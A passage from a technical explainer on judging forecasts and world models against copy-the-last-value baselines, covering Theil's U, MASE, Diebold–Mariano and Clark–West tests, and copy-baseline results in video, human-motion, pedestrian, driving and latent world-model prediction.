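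Other economic forecasts have had similar trouble. In 2001 Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian found that for 15 years no version of the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment, had forecast US inflation better than assuming that the next year would match the last. In research summarised by the CFA Institute, Spiwoks and colleagues examined professional forecasts for stock markets, interest rates and exchange rates in four countries and found that none beat the naive forecast. About 98% of the interest-rate forecasts correlated more closely with the market when they were made than with the market they were meant to predict. We can run the same check on any predictor by measuring whether its output is closer to its last input or to its target.

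### Theil's U and the mean absolute scaled error

The economist Henri Theil put the naive forecast into the score in the 1960s. In its simplest form, Theil's U is the model's RMSE divided by that of the no-change forecast:

U = √(Σ(ŷ_{t+1} − y_{t+1})² / Σ(y_t − y_{t+1})²).

A U of 1 means the forecast has the same error as copying the last value, and a perfect forecast has a U of 0. The squared-error skill against persistence is 1 − U². A report should give the formula for U, because Theil proposed another statistic, also called U, that doesn't use a naive forecast. In the table above, the best model for the pound at twelve months has a U of 1.23.

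The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) uses absolute errors instead. OTexts' *Further reading* credits it to Hyndman and Koehler (2006). They divided the model's mean absolute error on the test data by the mean absolute error of one-step copying on the training data:

MASE = mean |y_t − ŷ_t| over the test data / mean |y_t − y_{t−1}| over the training data.

Suppose the training values are 20, 24, 21, 26 and 22. They change by 4, 3, 5 and 4, so copying the previous value gives an average error of 4. The test values are 23, 22, 23 and 22, and the model forecasts 25, 24, 21 and 20. It misses by 2 each time, which gives a MASE of 2 / 4 = 0.5.

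The model's error in the test period was twice that of copying the previous value, although its MASE of 0.5 suggests that it halved copying's error. The series had become calmer, so copying would have missed by only 1 each time and had a MASE of 0.25. The fixed denominator is useful for comparing errors across series with different units, but a MASE below 1 doesn't establish that a model beat persistence. We also need copying's MASE on the test data. Conversely, a good forecast many steps ahead may have a MASE above 1 when the denominator measures only one-step changes.

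### Testing whether an advantage is real

A model may have a lower error than copying the last value because of a few lucky forecasts. When Meese and Rogoff wrote, the available test required independent, normally distributed errors and couldn't handle overlapping forecasts. Twelve-month forecasts made in January and February share eleven months, so an unexpected change in those months affects the errors of both.

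In 1995 Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a more general test. For each forecast, take the squared error of copying minus the squared error of the model, and call the difference d_t. The test statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(V / n),

where d̄ is the average difference, n is the number of forecasts and V is the variance of d_t with an allowance for correlation between nearby values. If the two methods are equally accurate, DM should usually fall between −1.96 and 1.96. The allowance for correlation matters for world models too, because consecutive frames are far from independent, and one remedy is to resample whole episodes.

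The Diebold–Mariano test is unreliable when the model contains the no-change forecast as a special case. For example, a model might forecast the next value as y_t + bx_t, where x_t is a predictor and b is a coefficient estimated from data. This is the no-change forecast when b = 0. If x_t has no predictive value, the estimate of b will still differ slightly from zero, and the model will add noise to what was already the best available forecast.

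Suppose the unpredictable steps have a variance of 1 and estimation noise adds 0.05. Copying then has an expected squared error of 1.00 and the model has 1.05, so a useless model should lose by 0.05. Now suppose x_t does help, and ignoring it raises copying's error to 1.05. The model's error is also 1.05, because the information it gains from x_t just offsets the noise. Since the expected errors are equal, the Diebold–Mariano test provides no evidence that x_t is useful, although it is. The usual normal critical values can also be wrong here.

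Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a correction in 2007. They add back the squared distance between the two forecasts, an estimate of the noise penalty:

c_t = (y_{t+1} − y_t)² − [(y_{t+1} − ŷ_{t+1})² − (ŷ_{t+1} − y_t)²].

They then test whether the average of c_t is above zero. Expanding the squares gives a much simpler expression:

c_t = 2 × (actual change) × (predicted change).

Against persistence, the Clark–West test checks whether predicted changes tend to go in the same direction as actual ones, with more weight on large changes. It doesn't check whether the model is more accurate. If a value rises by 1 and the model predicts a rise of 3, persistence has a squared error of 1 and the model has a squared error of 4, yet c_t is +6. A model that does this regularly will pass the test despite having negative skill. Murphy's decomposition, described earlier, also separates the correlation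 between this model's predicted changes and the actual ones from the error caused by predicting changes that are too large.

Molodtsova and Papell's 2009 results for Taylor-rule models relied on the Clark–West test, so they are evidence that the models contain useful information, which is a weaker claim than that their forecasts have smaller errors than the random walk's. Clark–West suits a researcher who wants to know whether a world model's predictor has learned anything about change. The size of the errors matters more for planning, because a planner uses the forecasts as they are. If the predictor was trained once and then frozen, the Diebold–Mariano test can compare its errors directly with those of the persistence baseline.

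### Machine learning meets the naive forecast

Machine-learning researchers came to forecasting later and often left out the naive comparison. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, wrote that they regularly found inadequate benchmarks in papers at leading AI conferences and journals, including some that had won best-paper awards. Some comparisons were unfair in a less obvious way, such as scoring models on absolute error when only the proposed model had been trained to minimise it.

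Hewamalage and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simulated random walk. Several machine-learning models produced forecasts that closely followed the naive forecast. By construction, none had a true advantage over it, so any lower error was due to chance. Their plots still looked impressive because a copied series has the right shape, only one step late. Readers notice the small horizontal gap between the curves instead of the vertical gap, which is the error. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend plotting forecasts against actual values, which removes the time axis.

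Beck, Dovern and Vogl (2025), in *Mind the naive forecast!*, ran a broader test with eight methods. Three came from statistics and econometrics, including ARIMA, which models a series by its own past values and errors. The other five were machine-learning methods, including LSTM networks, temporal fusion transformers and the decision-tree method XGBoost. On two popular datasets of exchange rates and stock prices, no method consistently beat the no-change forecast. Ranking complex models only against each other on these datasets is therefore of little use, since the best of them may be no better than repeating the last value. On price indices for the wider economy, which are more predictable, many methods beat the no-change forecast by a statistically significant margin. Machine-learning methods lost more accuracy than statistical ones on highly volatile series.

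More recent work finds much the same for financial markets. *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* (2026) applies about a dozen methods to standardised data. Asset returns were nearly unforecastable with every type of method, but machine-learning and hybrid methods did somewhat better than the others on bank indicators and on basis spreads, the gaps between closely related prices. Yet *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) still lists the lack of a naive forecast as a recurring fault in stock-index studies.

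Time-series foundation models are large networks trained on many series so that they can forecast a new one without further training. In a student thesis, Kourntidis tested three of them, TimesFM, Chronos and Sundial, on Microsoft's share price in 2,400 experiments. The naive forecast and ARIMA were strongest for prices at short horizons and during the 2022 downturn. One company's shares are a narrow test, but the result fits what Beck and colleagues found with smaller models.

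Foundation models do far better on data with more structure. *QUITOBENCH* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,290 series of traffic to applications run by Alipay, a Chinese payment platform. The forecasts reached 48 to 512 steps ahead. Copying the latest value would ignore the daily cycle, so the baseline was the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle. Its mean absolute error was 0.675. The foundation model Chronos-2 had less than half that error, at 0.314, as did CrossFormer, a network with about 1 million parameters trained on the Alipay data, at 0.279.

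Such gains depend heavily on the choice of data. Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeking SOTA* that the usual benchmarks consist mostly of series with strong, regular cycles, which obscures how much progress new models make. Xue and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by sampling almost equally from eight types of series, defined by trend strength, seasonality and regularity. Average errors still differed by a factor of 3.64 between types, mainly because some series were much easier to forecast than others.

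### When the target is unpredictable

A model that fails to beat copying the last value may have learned everything there was to learn. On a true random walk, the best possible skill against persistence is zero, however much data or computing power the model has. Before blaming the model, we need some idea of how well a perfect forecaster could have done.

Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Ranking*, define this limit with the conditional average E[y | x], the average outcome given the input x. No forecast from x has a lower expected squared error. If MSE\* is the error of this ideal forecast, the predictability of the target is

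P\* = 1 − MSE\* / Var(y).

P\* is 1 if the input fully determines the outcome and 0 if it doesn't help to predict the average outcome. Like variance explained, it doesn't compare the forecast with copying the last value. The relevant quantity for a persistence test is the highest possible skill against copying, 1 − MSE\* / MSE_copy. Take a stationary series in which only the last value carries information and the autocorrelation ρ is 0.99. The ideal forecast is damped persistence, so P\* is ρ², or 0.98. But copying already explains 98% of the variance, and the highest possible skill against it is (1 − ρ) / 2, or 0.005, so a model can add almost nothing even though the target is highly predictable.

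Nobody can calculate MSE\* exactly for real data, so researchers look for substitutes. Shu and Lampos (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Predictability Quantification of Multivariable Time Series*, propose a score called MAPS that needs no forecasting model. It rests on the idea that if a series is predictable, similar pasts should lead to similar futures. The calculation has four steps:

1. Cut the data into windows, each with a past and a future. One of their weather tasks uses 14 days of past and three days of future.
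2. For each window, find the few others with the most similar pasts. With 4,000 windows, the method uses 11.
3. Measure how closely the futures of those windows point in the same direction as the future of the original, using cosine similarity, and average the results.
4. Take the absolute value of each average, then average over all windows to get a score from 0 to 1.

On simple artificial series, MAPS was 1 for deterministic signals, about 0.77 for signals with added noise and nearly 0 for pure noise. On six more complex artificial systems whose true predictability Shu and Lampos could calculate, MAPS had a correlation of 0.963 with the true value. A score based on the error of copying had a correlation of 0.852 and often understated predictability at longer horizons. Copying may do poorly on a predictable series, such as a regular wave, simply because the series changes a lot.

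MAPS is less reliable when the test data differ from the training data. Shu and Lampos trained a weather model in one region and tested it in others. The MAPS score of the training data had a correlation of only 0.088 with the model's performance elsewhere. The correlation rose to 0.684 when they included data from the new region. A low score also doesn't prove that a target is unpredictable, since a different input might predict it.

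An unpredictable target can explain why a model's skill against copying is close to zero, but it can't by itself explain why the skill is far below zero. A forecaster that has the last observation can always repeat it, so the ideal forecast never has a higher expected squared error than copying. The navigation predictor described earlier had 5.4 times the squared error of copying, and the Meese–Rogoff models had larger errors than copying even when given the true future values of their inputs.

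## What did copy baselines show in video, motion and driving prediction?

Several published networks for predicting video, body movement and walking paths were less accurate than copy baselines, which involve no learning. Most of these results date from 2017 to 2023. Later models have usually beaten the same baselines, but the margin depends on how much is moving and what the baseline copies.

### A video network against a still frame

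*Decomposing Motion and Content for Natural Video Sequence Prediction* (Villegas, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced a network called MCnet. It extracts motion from the differences between recent frames and appearance from the last frame, then combines the two to predict the next frame. It predicts later frames by open-loop rollout.

"Decomposing Motion and Content for Natural Video Sequence Prediction" introduced MCnet, a video prediction model, and compared it in an appendix with repeating the last frame. MCnet did better on KTH, a set of videos of people walking, boxing or waving in front of plain backgrounds. On UCF-101, a set of YouTube clips with cluttered backgrounds and moving cameras, repeating the last frame scored higher overall.

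One of the two metrics was SSIM. The other was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which puts the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1,

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 / MSE),

in decibels, and higher is better. Suppose 2% of the pixels belong to a moving arm and copying gets each of them wrong by a squared error of 0.04. Everything else is still, so copying has an MSE of 0.0008 and a PSNR of 31.0. Now suppose a network halves the error on the arm but gets each background pixel wrong by 2.2% of the brightness range. Its MSE is 0.00087 and its PSNR is 30.6. The network predicted the motion far better and still lost, because it had to redraw a background that copying reproduced exactly.

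Blur is a common source of such background errors. As with weather maps, training on squared error rewards blurring where the outcome is uncertain. Blurring can lower the expected error for an arm that might move up or down, but it only adds error for a stationary brick wall. The blur can also build up as the network takes its own blurred frames as input, while a copied frame is as sharp at the eighth step as at the first.

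Villegas and colleagues then tried to remove the advantage copying gets from a still background by blanking out the pixels with little motion and scoring the rest. MCnet clearly beat copying on SSIM, but on PSNR it was ahead only for the first few steps and slightly behind after that. Villegas and colleagues suggest that its images had the right structure but not the exact pixel values. The training method may also have lowered its PSNR, since it rewarded realistic, sharp images, and a sharp edge in the wrong place produces more squared error than a blurred one.

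They also sorted the clips into ten groups by how much the picture changed. Copying did best in the groups with the least change, and MCnet did best in those with the most. The overall result therefore depended on how many nearly motionless clips UCF-101 contained.

Recent video models often predict latents instead of pixels, so they don't have to redraw the background. In a 2026 test by Maheshwari, V-JEPA 2.1 picked the true continuation of a household video from eleven candidates 74% of the time, and 44% of the time with its predictor switched off.

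### Holding a pose

A person's pose changes little in a tenth of a second, so the obvious baseline is to hold the last pose. Researchers call this the zero-velocity forecast. *On human motion prediction using recurrent neural networks* (Martinez, Black and Romero, 2017) compared it with three published recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and keep a memory of earlier steps. The comparison used motion-capture recordings of everyday activities. The table gives the error in the predicted joint angles (lower is better). For the published networks, it shows the lowest of the three errors.

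| Activity | Hold pose, 80 ms | Best published, 80 ms | New network, 80 ms | Hold pose, 400 ms | Best published, 400 ms | New network, 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 1.15 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Eating | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 1.46 | 0.76 |
| Smoking | 0.26 | 1.34 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 2.08 | 1.15 |
| Discussion | 0.31 | 1.22 | 0.31 | 1.04 | 1.93 | 1.09 |

Compared with a baseline that repeated the last observed pose, the published networks did worst at 80 milliseconds, when the person had hardly moved. Their predictions jumped away from that pose in the first frame. The networks generated each pose from scratch and had trained on inputs with added noise, which helped them produce plausible movement over several seconds but made the first frames less accurate.

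In response, Martinez and colleagues built the "new network" in the table. It predicts a change and adds it to the previous pose, so predicting no change reproduces the zero-velocity forecast exactly. This design is sensible for any slowly changing target because the network doesn't have to learn to copy before it can learn anything else. Even so, it beat the zero-velocity forecast only for walking and eating. For smoking it was worse at both horizons, with a skill of 1 − 1.15 / 0.95 = −0.21 at 400 milliseconds.

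*Predicting Long-Term Skeletal Motions by a Spatio-Temporal Hierarchical Recurrent Network* (2019) later confirmed that the zero-velocity forecast beat the same three networks. *PVRED* (2019) introduced a model that beat this forecast one second ahead on another motion-capture collection. The improvement varied by activity, which an average would hide. For walking, the model's error was 0.53, compared with 1.26 for the zero-velocity forecast, a skill of 0.58. For jumping, the errors were 1.75 and 1.77, a skill of 0.01.

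*KOALA* (2026) still uses the held-pose baseline, in a test of a system that forecasts body poses from disturbances in WiFi signals. One second ahead, the system's error was 65.7 mm and the held pose's was 91.9 mm, a skill of 0.29. The held pose was itself estimated from the WiFi signals, so some of the system's advantage could come from correcting a poor starting pose rather than anticipating movement.

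### Constant velocity is persistence for moving things

Holding the last position is a poor forecast for someone who is walking. At 1.4 metres a second, a pedestrian covers 6.7 metres in 4.8 seconds, and a forecast that leaves them where they were will be wrong by that distance. Almost any model could beat it. What does persist is the pedestrian's speed and direction, so the natural baseline copies those:

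copy the position: p̂_{t+k} = p_t

copy the velocity: p̂_{t+k} = p_t + k(p_t − p_{t−1}).

Here p_t is the position at step t and k is the number of steps ahead. One step ahead, the first forecast is off by the distance walked in that step, and the second only by the change in that distance from the previous step. The two forecasts would be identical for an observer walking alongside at the same velocity. Smart persistence in solar forecasting applies the same idea.

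*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) tested the constant velocity forecast on 1,950 pedestrians in five outdoor scenes. Each method received up to 3.2 seconds of a person's path and predicted the next 4.8 seconds. The learned methods were trained on four scenes and tested on the fifth.

| Method | Average error (m) | Error at the last step (m) |
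|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| RED (neural network) | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| SR-LSTM (neural network) | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Linear regression | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.84 | 2.11 |

The constant-velocity baseline uses only the last two positions and needs no training. Constant acceleration uses three and did far worse, because a small error in the estimated acceleration causes a position error that grows with the square of the horizon. A baseline that uses more of the recent motion therefore isn't necessarily harder to beat.

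Some networks predict many possible paths, and the usual score for them counts only the best of 20. To compare on equal terms, Schöller and colleagues made 20 copies of the constant-velocity path and turned each by a random angle. The best copy had an average error of 0.28 metres, compared with 0.32 for S-GAN, the better of two such networks. S-GAN had the lower error in three of the five scenes, though, and constant velocity had the better average because of the other two. The score also makes both methods look more accurate, since it picks the best path after the true one is known.

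The networks did so badly despite having more information partly because they had learned the layout of the training scenes. In one scene, outside a hotel, most people walked at right angles to the main direction in the other scenes. A simple network had an average error of 1.59 metres there. The error fell to 0.30 metres when the network received movements instead of map positions and was trained on randomly rotated paths.

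That repair reduced the simple network's average error over all scenes from 0.74 to 0.42 metres, still slightly above that of constant velocity. Neither shortening its history to a single movement nor giving it the true future paths of a pedestrian's 12 nearest neighbours made a real difference. The neighbours' paths should have helped if people's reactions to one another mattered much. In these scenes, the last movement seems to have contained nearly all the information the networks could use.

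Constant velocity is a weaker baseline over longer distances, where people turn corners and head for doors. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) compared it with a model built from groups of recorded routes. The model's predictions included the correct final destination 95% of the time, while constant velocity was right 39% of the time. The model had an easier test because it could list several possible destinations, but constant velocity also can't predict a turn that hasn't started.

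Robot builders still assume constant velocity when predicting motion over short horizons. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) assumes constant velocity for pedestrians on straight paths and a constant turn rate for those moving in circles.

### Planning a drive without looking at the road

A moving car also tends to keep moving in the same way, which undermined a popular test of self-driving systems. The test used nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. A planner received the recorded sensor data, proposed a path for the next three seconds, and was scored mainly on the distance between that path and the one the human driver took. The test is open-loop, meaning that the car follows its recorded route whatever path the planner proposes.

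*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that used no cameras or other sensors to see the road. It was a small network that took 21 numbers describing the car's recent path, velocity, acceleration and instruction to turn or go straight. Its planned paths were on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading planner that used cameras as well as the car's own motion.

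Most of the accuracy came from the car's motion. With only the recent path as input, the small network's error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49, then adding velocity reduced it to 0.35 and adding the instruction to 0.29. The instruction also hinted at the answer, because it depended on whether the car moved more than two metres sideways over the next three seconds.

The small network collided slightly more often than VAD, in 0.19% of cases compared with 0.14%. This was a difference of two or three cases out of 4,819, too few to tell which planner was safer.

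In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) added a true constant-velocity planner, which drives straight ahead at the current speed. They also measured how often each planned path crossed the edge of the road. Their small network, Ego-MLP, does not use the past path. The table gives each planner's skill relative to constant velocity, based on distance.

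| Planner | Average distance (m) | Skill | Crossed road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.83 | 0 | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.58 | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 | 0.55 | 2.47% |
| VAD, cameras without own motion | 1.25 | −0.51 | 3.82% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 | 0.45 | 1.59% |
| UniAD, cameras without own motion | 1.03 | −0.24 | 1.93% |

Without direct information about the car's motion, both camera planners did worse on distance than the constant-velocity baseline. But they left the road much less often, so the cameras did help, though this barely affected the main score. Li and colleagues calculate that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead, where the current speed and direction are usually enough to predict the car's path.

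VAD relied too heavily on the car's speed. When Li and colleagues replaced its camera images with blank ones, it could no longer detect anything around the car, but its planning scores hardly changed. When they gave it a speed of 100 metres a second, its plans became highly impractical.

One remedy is a closed-loop test, in which the car follows the planner's path and other road users can react, so a planner that ignores a stopped lorry hits it. Bench2Drive (2024) runs such tests in a driving simulator, though Li and colleagues point out that simulated traffic and sensor images still differ from real ones. NAVSIM (2024) keeps recorded data but filters out many scenes that a constant-velocity baseline handles well.

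### Copying a scene from a moving car

Driving world models predict the car's surroundings as well as its path. Many divide the space around the car into small cubes called voxels and predict which will be occupied and by what. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of voxels occupied in both the prediction and the truth, divided by the number occupied in either. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average of this score over classes such as cars, pedestrians and road surface.

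*OccWorld* (2023), which introduced an early model of this kind, reports a "Copy&Paste" row that repeats the current scene. It also gives the model's score for compressing and reconstructing the current scene with no forecasting at all, which was an mIoU of 66.38%. Since forecasts go through the same decoder, that is a more realistic ceiling than 100%. The table converts the results to skill with each ceiling:

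| | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, mIoU (%) | 14.91 | 10.54 | 8.52 |
| OccWorld, mIoU (%) | 25.78 | 15.14 | 10.51 |
| Skill, ceiling of 100% | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Skill, ceiling of 66.38% | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

OccWorld and the copy baseline both received the true current scene as input. OccWorld was clearly better at predicting one second ahead, but its lead had almost disappeared at three seconds, even allowing for the lower ceiling.

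The copy was also weaker than it needed to be, because it ignored the car's motion. The voxel grid moves with the car, so if the car drives forward 10 metres, a wall that was 20 metres ahead should now be 10 metres ahead, but a plain copy leaves it at 20. The car's planned motion is already known, so a better baseline, equivalent to constant velocity, shifts the scene by that amount before copying it.

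Some newer models build the shift into their design. *FreeOcc* (Zhang, Metari and colleagues, 2026) uses the planned route to shift the current scene and trains the network only on what the shift doesn't account for, such as other traffic and areas coming into view.

Scores have risen a great deal since 2023. *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still includes the copy baseline. *Write, Evolve, Read* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a longer comparison on the same benchmark but omits that baseline. Among its models that start from the true current scene, GAST scores best, with an mIoU of 45.33% averaged over the three horizons. Measured against the plain copy's average of 11.33% and a ceiling of 100%, GAST has a skill of 0.38, compared with 0.07 for OccWorld. GAST also shifts the current scene to the car's future positions, so an unknown part of its skill comes from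 the shift alone.

Wang and colleagues made the comparison with a shifted copy for SparseWorld-TC, previously the best model that works from cameras. They took the model's own estimate of the current scene, moved it to the car's future position and scored it separately on three kinds of occupied space:

- In space that the cameras had seen and that stayed the same, the copy had an IoU of 48.68% and the model 51.07%, a skill of 0.05.
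- In space that they had seen but that had since changed, the figures were 26.33% and 45.35%, a skill of 0.26.
- In space that they had never seen, the copy scored 0 and the model 40.92%, a skill of 0.41.

About four-fifths of the space occupied one second ahead is in the first group, where nothing has changed. An accurate copy of the current scene should be nearly perfect there, so a score below 50% means that the model represented the present scene poorly. It forecast changes in the remaining fifth reasonably well.

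Wang and colleagues therefore built a model, PersistWorld, that keeps a 3D record of what its cameras have seen over the last few seconds. Its IoU was 70.86% in unchanged space, and it also did better in unseen space, at 62.71%. Much of the improvement came from a better memory of the present, which a reader could easily mistake for better forecasting when given only a single accuracy score. The test gave the model the car's true future positions, whereas a real car would have only its planned ones.

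### Adding a ceiling to the table

Researchers who forecast segmentation maps, which label every pixel of a future image as road, car, person and so on, often report two reference scores. One comes from copying the last map. The other, called the oracle, comes from applying the labelling system to the real future image. A forecast that relies on the same labelling system should not be expected to do much better than the oracle, so any benefit from learning should appear in the range between the two scores.

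The same approach works for models that forecast latents and decode them into images. Surazhsky and colleagues measured both references for DINO-WM on the block-pushing task described earlier. The oracle is the true next frame's latent, passed through DINO-WM's decoder.

| | LPIPS (lower is better) | SSIM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the previous frame | 0.0352 | 0.9654 |
| DINO-WM's prediction | 0.0067 | 0.9867 |
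| Oracle | 0.0045 | 0.9952 |
| Skill, perfect image as ceiling | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Skill, oracle as ceiling | 0.93 | 0.71 |

For LPIPS, the last row is (0.0352 − 0.0067) / (0.0352 − 0.0045) = 0.93. The higher figure is a fairer measure of the predictor because it doesn't count the decoder's flaws against it, while the lower one is a fairer measure of the whole system. Readers can calculate both if a report gives all three raw scores.

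The oracle shows that even a perfect latent forecast would leave an LPIPS of 0.0045. A better predictor could therefore remove only about a third of DINO-WM's error on that metric, and removing the rest would require a better decoder.

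## How high does copying score in latent world models?

Copying the previous latent explains 81% to 99% of the variance of the visual latents in four public world models. But if the scorer first averages each latent over the whole image, the same copies explain at most 40%, and in one environment they do worse than always guessing the mean.

### Four released models

These figures come from Surazhsky and colleagues, who ran four models, each with its own code, on 1,024 short stretches of that model's validation recordings. The first is DINO-WM, which has 196 patch vectors of 384 numbers, or channels, each. Terver, Yang and colleagues released the next two, a retrain of DINO-WM at Meta and a model called JEPA-WM, as part of *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (2025), a study of which design choices help such models plan. Like DINO-WM, both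 use a frozen DINOv2 encoder, but they have 256 patches. The fourth is LeWM, which has a single vector of 192 numbers.

The environments are simple simulations. In PointMaze a ball with inertia rolls through a maze, in PushT an agent pushes a T-shaped block, and in Wall an agent moves between two rooms through a door. Surazhsky and colleagues tested the patch models on all three and LeWM on PushT.

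Each model predicted one step ahead from true latents, and a step covered five simulator frames. Zhou and colleagues introduced this gap in DINO-WM because neighbouring frames can be so similar that predicting the next one barely tests a model. Even with the gap, copying scored above 0.5 in 28 of the 38 combinations of model, environment and read-out.

A read-out is the choice of which parts of a latent to score together. Surazhsky and colleagues used three read-outs for the visual latents (pooled, per patch and per dimension) and a fourth for the body state. The body state is a few numbers describing the agent itself, which the patch models also predict. Copying scored above 0.5 in all 18 per-patch and per-dimension cases, both LeWM cases and eight of the nine body-state cases, but in none of the nine pooled cases.

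### One copied latent, three scores

A toy example shows how the same copy can get such different scores. Suppose an image has two patches, and the encoder gives each patch two channels, A and B. The recording repeats the sequence of scenes X, X, X, Y, Y, Y.

| | Patch 1, A | Patch 1, B | Patch 2, A | Patch 2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene X | 0 | 10 | 6 | 15 |
| Scene Y | 2 | 10 | 6 | 15 |

Only one number ever changes. In a cycle of six predictions, copying is exactly right four times and gets that number wrong by 2 twice. Variance explained compares these errors with the errors of always guessing the average, and each read-out uses a different average:

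1. Pooled: average the two patches, which gives (3, 12.5) for X and (4, 12.5) for Y. Copying is now wrong by 1 twice, for a total squared error of 2. The average over the cycle is (3.5, 12.5), and guessing it is wrong by 0.5 six times, for a total of 1.5. Copying scores 1 − 2/1.5 = −0.33.
2. Per patch: keep the patches separate, but compare both with the same average, 3.5 for channel A and 12.5 for channel B. Copying's total squared error is 2 × 2² = 8. Guessing the average has a total of 156, because patch 1 is always below average and patch 2 is always above it. Copying scores 1 − 8/156 = 0.95.
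3. Per dimension: keep the channels separate, but compare both with the same average, 5.5 for patch 1 and 10.5 for patch 2. Copying's total is still 8. Guessing the average now has a total of 492, because channel A is always far below it and channel B far above. Copying scores 1 − 8/492 = 0.98.

The numbers in the example are made up to match PointMaze, where copying DINO-WM's latents scores −0.33 pooled, 0.95 per patch and 0.98 per dimension.

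The two high scores come largely from differences that never change. A patch of wall looks different from a patch of floor in every frame, and some channels always have higher values than others. Copying reproduces these differences perfectly, while a single average misses them.

Pooling removes the fixed differences between patches, and in PointMaze what remains changes quickly. The formula floor = 2ρ − 1 implies that the pooled latent correlates with its successor at only about 0.33, compared with 0.97 per patch.

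The pooled score may not be more reliable, because averaging over the image discards much of the information about where things are, which is most of what matters for a ball in a maze. In PushT, which requires precise positions, Zhou and colleagues found that planning succeeded at most 44% of the time with encoders that reduce the image to one vector, compared with 90% with the patch grid.

### Why separately trained models share a floor

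The table gives the persistence floor for each patch model.

| Environment | Read-out | DINO-WM | Meta's retrain | JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | Pooled | −0.331 | −0.366 | −0.387 |
| | Per patch | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| | Per dimension | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.988 |
| | Body state | 0.543 | 0.596 | 0.698 |
| PushT | Pooled | 0.351 | 0.361 | 0.401 |
| | Per patch | 0.854 | 0.874 | 0.868 |
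| | Per dimension | 0.946 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| | Body state | 0.756 | 0.836 | 0.345 |
| Wall | Pooled | 0.156 | 0.257 | 0.259 |
| | Per patch | 0.874 | 0.902 | 0.889 |
| | Per dimension | 0.962 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| | Body state | 0.979 | 0.978 | 0.979 |

Two teams trained these models with different code, image resolutions and predictors, but within each environment the per-dimension floors agree to within 0.005 and the per-patch floors to within 0.03. The floor does not depend on the predictor, and the models share the same data and the same family of frozen encoder, so little remains that could make the floors differ. A researcher training another predictor on these latents can use these floors as the approximate scores to beat.

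The pooled floors, which average over either 196 or 256 patches, differ by up to 0.10. The difference in patch count can't fully explain this, because the floors of the two models with 256 patches also differ by up to 0.04.

The body-state floors can differ far more, by 0.49 in PushT. Terver and colleagues train the body-state encoder together with the predictor, so each model has its own target. An encoder that gives more weight to a fast-changing quantity will have a lower floor than one that favors a slow-changing quantity. Body-state scores therefore can't be compared between models, even on identical recordings.

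LeWM also learns its own encoder, but the choice of read-out hardly affects its floor. Copying scores 0.8103 when the vector counts as a whole and 0.8108 when each of its 192 numbers counts separately. LeWM has no patches with different averages to inflate the score, and its training pushes each of the 192 numbers towards the same bell curve centred on zero. A floor of 0.81 is still high, so fixed differences aren't the only reason copying scores well.

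All three simulations have still backgrounds, which favour copying. In *Back to the Features*, Baldassarre, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) tested a copy baseline on real video. They trained a simple labelling layer on DINOv2 latents, then applied it to copied latents instead of future ones. The table gives label accuracy as mean IoU, in per cent.

| Videos | True future latent | Copy, 0.2 seconds | Copy, 0.5 seconds |
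|---|---|---|---|
| VSPW, varied scenes | 52.8 | 47.9 | 42.1 |
| Cityscapes, urban driving | 68.6 | 53.2 | 39.7 |

On VSPW, copying reached 91% of the achievable score at 0.2 seconds and 80% at half a second. It was more accurate at both horizons than COSMOS, a video generator with up to 12 billion parameters. On the driving videos, where the camera moves, copying reached only 58% at half a second and COSMOS was more accurate. Copying can therefore score high outside toy environments too, but its score depends heavily on how much the camera moves.

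Copying's score also depends on the horizon, and Surazhsky and colleagues measured only one step. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a much longer test on a reproduction of LeWM, in another two-room environment. At 75 simulator steps ahead, the model's error was 0.189 times that of assuming nothing had moved.

### Why skill doesn't depend on the read-out's average

A separate pass mark for each read-out, such as 0.95 per dimension, would not be enough, because floors vary between environments too. A per-patch score of 0.9 would beat copying in PushT and lose to it in PointMaze. Skill against persistence, which Surazhsky and colleagues call lift, avoids this problem.

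To see why, take two read-outs that score the same predictions. As before, A, B and S are the mean squared errors of the model, of copying and of guessing the average. The skill is

skill = [(1 − A/S) − (1 − B/S)] / [1 − (1 − B/S)] = [(B − A)/S] / [B/S] = 1 − A/B.

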